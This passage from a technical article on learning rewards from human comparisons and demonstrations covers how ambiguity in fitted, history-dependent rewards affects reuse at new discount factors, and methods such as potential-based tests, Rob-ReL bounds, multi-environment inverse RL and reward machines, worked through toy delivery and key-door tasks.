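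A real network's errors are correlated because it tends to treat similar trajectories alike. This leaves fewer separate chances for a large error, but a single mistake, such as rewarding the agent for reaching the door without the key, can raise the apparent value of many trajectories.

Zhan's group designed its method to counter this. The learner keeps every candidate reward that explains the answers nearly as well as the best one, and rates each policy by the candidate least favourable to it. Comparisons determine only differences in return, so the rating is relative to a reference, such as the average return of the recorded trajectories. If the reference is the route past the key and the candidates are the true reward and the memoryless reward, the route past the key rates 0 under both. The shortcut rates −6 under the true reward and +4 under the memoryless one, so its worst rating is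 −6 and the agent goes past the key.

With this caution, the data need to cover only the target policy, whereas the bound by Jia's group also requires coverage of whatever policy the agent chooses. If the recorded trajectories are the reference, the learned policy also does at least as well as the policy that produced them, with high probability. However, the cautious agent would miss a gain of 4 if the door really did give the reward without the key. The exact search is also computationally hard in general, so the paper suggests using a penalty instead in practice.

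The method still depends on realizability. If all the candidate rewards give −1 per step and +10 at the door regardless of the key, the shortcut's return is 4 higher than the other route's even under the least favourable candidate. A cautious agent then takes the shortcut too.

Experiments have not yet shown how often trained networks make such mistakes. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton to supply preferences between trajectory segments, then either fits the reward once or refines the reward and the policy in a loop. It reports effective policies in grid-based and continuous tasks, but its proof of near-optimality assumes sufficient exploration and a reward model that can express the true objective. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that fits a history-dependent reward to comparisons and then measures its accuracy on kinds of sequences deliberately left out of the training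 data. Agents' scores are only indirect evidence of a learned reward's accuracy, because an agent can do badly with a correct reward if its training fails.

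## How can one check a learned reward before reusing it, and what extra data would help?

A designer who has only a fitted reward and the comparisons used to fit it cannot tell whether the reward resembles r or r′ in the depot task. How the designer can address this depends on what the new use of the reward should preserve.

Often the designer lowers the discount factor only to make training more stable. People judged whole outcomes, and the agent should still choose the outcomes they preferred. In the depot task, it should take the route via A, which has a return of 10, whatever γ′ is. The step rewards then matter only for producing the right totals.

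In other cases, the discount factor changes because the person's attitude to delay has changed. Somebody who needs money soon may prefer a small early payment to a large late one, so the agent has to know when each part of the return arrives. Comparisons of complete trajectories don't contain this information. At γ′ = 0.9, an impatient person should go via A if r is right and via B if r′ is right, and only new data can show which reward is right.

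### Keeping the ranking of complete trajectories

If only the ranking matters, the designer can ignore how the model divides the return and pay all of it at the end. The agent gets 0 at every step but the last, and then the sum of the model's rewards for the whole trajectory, calculated with the discount factor from the fit. If every episode has T steps, a trajectory's return at γ′ is

γ′ᵀ⁻¹ · G(τ),

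so every policy's expected return shrinks by the same factor and the ranking survives any γ′ above 0. At γ′ = 0.9, the route via A is worth 8.1 and the route via B 6.48, whether the fitted reward was r or r′.

When trajectories differ in length, discounting may change their ranking. At γ′ = 0.9, a return of 10 received at the third step is worth 8.1, less than a return of 9 received at the first. Negative returns cause the opposite error, because an agent that can't avoid a loss gains by postponing it. The ranking also depends on the shared constant, which comparisons don't determine. Subtracting 5 from both returns changes no predicted answer, but the longer trajectory is then worth more after discounting (4.05 versus 4).

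One remedy is to add empty steps until all episodes have the same length, and to give the final reward at the last step. Another is to divide the final reward by γ′ᵀ⁻¹. The agent then receives about 12.3 at the third step, which discounts to 10. In long episodes such rewards become very large, as with the rescaling of step rewards described earlier.

Giving the reward only at the end also leaves the agent without guidance until then, which slows learning. The designer can restore some guidance by adding γ′Φ(h′) − Φ(h) to the rewards, where Φ is 0 at the start and the end. This is ordinary potential shaping, and it doesn't change the optimal policies here because it uses the agent's own discount factor.

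Another option is to spread the return evenly over the steps, which multiplies every return by the same factor if all episodes have the same length. But the reward for the first step then depends on how the episode ends, so the designer can only assign it afterwards, to recorded trajectories. This can mislead an agent even with a discount factor of 1. Suppose that in a two-step task, A leads to a single final step, for a return of 9, while B leads to a choice between a good final step, for a return of 10, and a bad one, for a return of 2. Even spreading gives 4.5 per step via A, 5 per step on the good route via B and 1 per step on the bad one. If the agent has tried both final steps from B equally often, its average reward for going to B is 3. Q-learning adds the best reward available from there, 5, and values B at 8. The agent therefore prefers A, which it values at 9, although the best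 route goes via B.

*Calculus on MDPs* describes a standard representative for each group of Markov rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It is the only reward in the group with zero divergence, meaning that at every state, the weighted sum of the rewards for leaving equals γ times the weighted sum of the rewards for entering. It also has the smallest weighted sum of squares in the group. Computing it requires no information about how the current episode will end, but the result depends on the weights that the designer gives to the transitions.

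On a tree of histories, unrestricted potentials could turn every reward into 0, so we have to keep Φ at 0 at the start and the end and require zero divergence only at the histories in between. With equal weights and γ = 1, both r and r′ then become 10/3 per step via A and 8/3 per step via B.

This representative may not preserve the ranking at a new discount factor. Suppose route A leads to a single final step, for a return of 10, and route B leads to a choice of two final steps, each for a return of 9.9. The zero-divergence rewards are 5 then 5 on A, and 6.6 then 3.3 on B, because the two possible final rewards of 3.3 must add up to 6.6. At γ′ = 0.9, A is worth 9.5 and B 9.57, so the agent picks the slightly worse route because it has more branches. *Calculus on MDPs* proposes these representatives mainly for measuring how far apart two rewards are, and this problem does not arise in that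 use if the discount factor is correct.

### Asking about unfinished trajectories

If the timing of reward matters, people have to judge histories that stop at different points. Let G(h) be the total for a history h of n steps, and let h′ be the same history with one more step. The reward for that step is

(G(h′) − G(h)) / γⁿ,

and any constant shared by all the totals cancels out. On the route via B, the totals are 0, 0 and 8 under r, and 20, 20 and 8 under r′.

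To tell these two rewards apart, it is enough to ask people whether it is better to stop at B or to complete the route via A. Under r, stopping at B totals 0 and completing the route totals 10, so nearly everyone should choose the route. Under r′, the totals are 20 and 10, so nearly everyone should choose to stop at B. Measuring the reward for going to B takes a question whose options have closer totals, such as whether to stop at A or at B. Under r, people would choose A about 73 per cent of the time.

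Without assumptions about the reward, each unfinished history needs at least one comparison of its own, and large tasks have too many histories to cover them all. It makes sense to start with those on which several fitted models disagree about the total reward so far.

A serious objection is that people may judge an unfinished trajectory by where it is heading. A person who sees the agent at B may add the reward still to come, which gives a value of 8 under both rewards (0 + 8 under r and 20 − 12 under r′). Both rewards then predict that 88 per cent of people will prefer to complete the route via A, so the question no longer distinguishes between them. Taking differences between such judgements would give rewards of 10, 0 and 0 via A and 8, 0 and 0 via B. These have the right returns, but their timing reflects people's forecasts. Knox and colleagues' regret-based model of preferences also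 lets the future beyond a clip affect the answer.

If the designer tells people that the episode really ends at B, for instance because the agent's battery has run out, they judge a different event: a parcel stranded on the way. If that outcome is worth −50, taking differences gives the last step 8 + 50 = 58 for avoiding it. This number is right if γ′ represents a chance that the episode ends after each step, since some parcels will then be stranded, but wrong if γ′ represents impatience, because every parcel still arrives.

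The judges may already discount later rewards in their totals. In the gym example, differences between one judge's totals would give rewards of −1, −8 and 10, although the undiscounted values were −1, −16 and 30. To serve a more patient person, the designer needs the undiscounted values, and can recover them by asking the judge to value the same benefit at different times. If the benefit is worth 30 at once, 15 one step later and 10 two steps later, the judge's weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and dividing the rewards by these weights gives the undiscounted values.

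### Testing whether the ambiguity changes the policy

A designer can test without new data whether the undetermined part of the reward affects the agent's choices. One way is to fit several reward models to the same comparisons, using different random starting values and network designs, and keep those that predict held-out answers about equally well. The designer then trains an agent on each model in the new setting and compares the policies. If the agents choose different routes, the comparisons did not determine which route the agent should take, and it would be useful to ask people to compare those routes next.

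For a new discount factor, part of this test needs no training. The designer can calculate the history potential between two fitted models without knowing the true reward, then use the earlier formula for D to find how far apart their returns will be at γ′. At γ′ = 0.9, the return via B differs by 3.8 between r and r′. This is more than A's lead of 1.81 under r, so the two rewards may favor different policies.

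Skalse and Abate's distance between rewards can serve the same purpose. They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution, then scale both results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The first step depends on the discount factor and the dynamics, so the designer should use those of the new task. With histories as states, the distance between r and r′ is 0 at the original discount factor but 1, the maximum, at 0.9, because there the two rewards rank the only two routes in opposite orders.

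Agreement between fitted models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since models of the same kind can share a mistake. In the door task, for example, every memoryless model sends the agent through the shortcut. In a stricter test, the designer adds γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) to the fitted step rewards, where the potential Φ is 0 at the start and end of every episode, and looks for the smallest Φ that changes the optimal policy. Because Φ is 0 at those points, the altered reward predicts exactly the same answers to comparisons of complete trajectories.

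In the depot task at γ′ = 0.9, with r as the fitted reward, a potential on the route via B alone must exceed about 9.5 to reverse the choice of A. If the two routes have potentials of opposite sign, a magnitude of 4.8 on each is enough. At γ′ = 0.99, these thresholds rise to 99.5 and about 50. The choice of A is therefore reasonably safe at either discount factor if separately fitted models typically differ by potentials of 1 or 2, but only at 0.99 if they differ by 20. In a task with too many histories to search by hand, a second network could represent the potential, with a penalty on the potential's magnitude.

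Adding a potential leaves every complete return unchanged, so it can't reveal problems with new dynamics or missing trajectories. To check for those problems, the designer can refit the model with a bonus for giving some new trajectory a high return, and see whether the model's predictions get worse. In the door task, the predictions would not get worse at all.

Trained agents can also differ because training failed for one of them. Exact planning avoids this problem in a small task. In a large task, it helps to calculate the returns of a fixed list of candidate trajectories under each model.

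### A range for the difference between two policies

Lazzati and Metelli make the search for the worst case systematic, at least when the question is how much better one given policy is than another. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the smallest and largest differences in the two policies' expected returns, m and M, among all rewards that fit the feedback. It returns the midpoint (M + m)/2 as an estimate of the difference, rather than returning a reward. The error is then at most (M − m)/2, and no other estimate has a lower worst-case error.

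In the paper's illustration, an agent drives for five steps along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, and has given six pieces of feedback in the form of demonstrations and comparisons. The aim is to estimate how much better it is to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with an error of up to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits could give an error of up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback does not show which policy is better, and the sensible response would be to collect more.

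The same calculation works for the depot task at γ′ = 0.9, if we take the returns of 10 and 8 as known. Without a limit on the step rewards, A's lead over B could be any number. If each step reward must lie between −10 and 10, the lead is between −2 and 5.6. The midpoint, 1.8, favours A, but B could still be better.

If no step reward can be negative, the return at γ′ lies between γ′ᵀ⁻¹G and G, because discounting removes the most when all the reward comes at the last step and nothing when it all comes at the first. The range is 8.1 to 10 for A and 6.48 to 8 for B, so A's return is certain to be higher, by at least 0.1. The assumption may be false, however, and r′ violates it. The bounds are also less useful in long episodes, where they are further apart.

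Rob-ReL assumes rewards between 0 and 1 that depend on the state, the action and the time step. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the task. But if the states are whole histories, the size of the task grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their framework also covers cases where the designer needs a reward as the output. The reward with the lowest worst-case error may then not fit the feedback, because it lies in the middle of the candidates.

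### Demonstrations from other environments

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers often reduce ambiguity by observing the same person in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a reward that depends on the state and action, and a person who chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n·k numbers. The person's choice probabilities supply only n·(k − 1), because they add up to 1 in each state. A single environment therefore leaves n numbers, the values of the states, undetermined. A second environment with the same reward adds equations, and if the two environments are different enough, the reward is unique up to a constant.

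A learner that can choose the environments may need very few of them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers rewards that depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1. The learner builds a task in which the person demonstrating can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with a reward of 0. It then adds a known bonus or penalty to each state's reward. The person's choice shows whether the unknown reward plus the added amount is above 0, so each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01.

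None of this can separate return-equivalent rewards if the discount factor and episode length stay fixed. Such rewards give the same differences in value between actions after every history, whatever the dynamics, so even a person who makes mistakes behaves identically under r and r′ in every environment. The positive results depend on restricting the reward. Amin's group excludes potentials by letting the reward depend only on the state. Cao's group doesn't let the reward depend on the next state, so a potential enters only through its average over next states. That average changes with the dynamics, so a second environment reveals the potential. If the reward can depend on the next state or the whole history, the same potential is consistent with behavior in every environment.

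Demonstrations with a different discount factor can reveal a potential. A person with γ′ = 0.9 would usually go via A under r and via B under r′. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors can be enough to determine a reward for states and actions up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition as the rank of a matrix. In a deterministic environment, this condition can be checked on a graph that links two states whenever some state offers a choice between them. The two discount factors are enough if and only if the graph connects all the states.

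If the states are histories, the condition fails, because a line can only connect two histories that differ in their last step. In the depot task, for example, rewards of 18, −38 and 28 via B give the same returns as r, 8 at γ = 1 and 6.48 at γ′ = 0.9, so demonstrations at these two discount factors can't distinguish them from r. But at γ′ = 0.5 the route via B is worth 6 under these rewards and 2 under r, while the route via A is worth 3.25, so B is optimal under these rewards and A under r. Observing the person's choice probabilities at three discount factors would determine the difference between the two routes' rewards at each of the three steps. An episode of 100 steps would require 100 discount factors.

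The learner must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small test of what happens when they are unknown, using two experts' policies and many pairs of discount factors. Each pair led to a reward that reproduced the experts' behaviour, but about 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. A bonus for sunny days doesn't affect the demonstrators' choices, so it can't be inferred from them. The number of steps taken so far is another such variable, and every history contains it. A reward that depends only on the step number doesn't change which policy is optimal if all episodes have the same length,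 but it can if the agent is able to end an episode early.

Even for rewards on states and actions, two environments that satisfy the rank condition may not be enough in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-state example in which the true reward is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The agent's actions have no effect on the next state in one environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the other. The rank condition holds, but the expert's behaviour is almost the same as that of an expert who wants to avoid the second state. A learner with a finite number of demonstrations may therefore recover the reward with its sign reversed, which leads to very poor behaviour in an environment where the agent can choose its state.

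They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If the experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then an agent trained on it in any other environment falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

ε / sin²(θ/2).

For small angles, halving θ roughly quadruples this bound. The constant can be enormous, as the paper notes, but its experiments support the general pattern. The researchers learned rewards from two experts who acted in a grid world under different wind directions, then tested the rewards under a third wind direction and with rearranged actions. The rewards transferred better when stronger wind made the two experts' environments more different.

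Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to sufficiently similar environments. Their result covers bounded rewards that depend only on the state and action. It is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse the ranking of policies, because that theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state and can be as large as necessary.

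### Limiting the memory

A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends on only a few facts about the past. In a building with 100 positions, a reward machine with two internal states leaves at most 200 potentials undetermined, one for each pair of position and machine state, no matter how many histories there are.

If the machine's rewards depend only on its own state and on events such as picking up the key, even fewer remain. In the chest task at γ = 1, the comparisons then fit a reward of −1 + K for picking up the key, 10 − K for opening the chest, and −1 for every other step. K = 0 gives the chest reward and K = 10 the key reward. Apart from the shared constant, only K is undetermined. If people judge only what has happened so far, a comparison between stopping right after picking up the key and stopping after one ordinary step would determine K. Without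 such a comparison, K can be arbitrarily large, so a small machine makes the missing information easier to collect, but that information is still needed.

The assumption leads to errors if the machine leaves out something that affects the reward. Suppose the agent also needs a torch to open the chest, so a run with the key is worth 8 with the torch and −2 without it. When people compare these runs with another run worth 3, they prefer the run with the torch more than 99 per cent of the time and the run without it less than 1 per cent of the time. If half the runs include the torch, a machine that tracks only the key predicts that people will prefer each run 50 per cent of the time, and so assigns each a value of 3. In a new environment without torches, it overestimates the value of every run with the key by 5.

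In this case, the designer can notice the mistake because the average loss on the comparisons is 0.69 when it could be about 0.04. If the data contain no run without a torch, nothing looks wrong. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several machines can agree on every sequence of events that an environment permits but differ on others. Choosing the smallest machine that fits the data doesn't guarantee a correct one. In the door task, that machine has a single state, so it cannot record whether the agent has the key. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that the smallest machine is not necessarily the best one when the agent can't observe the full state.

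Researchers have begun to learn such machines from both kinds of data. Hsiung and colleagues use comparisons and a teacher's corrections. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (2024) cites related work by Shah and colleagues (2023), which combines comparisons with questions about whether a single sequence meets a specification.

Other methods start from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) recovers a reward machine from an optimal policy, given an upper limit on the number of its states, but can only narrow the answer to a group of machines that cannot be distinguished using the policy alone. Shehab and colleagues reduce the data needed by letting the learner request longer versions of particular trajectories.

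The two kinds of data could complement each other. A person who goes back for the key before trying the chest shows that the key matters, which helps identify the right memory. Comparisons of complete runs measure how much the key matters. Neither kind determines K, so the designer would still have to ask about a run that stops with the key in hand.
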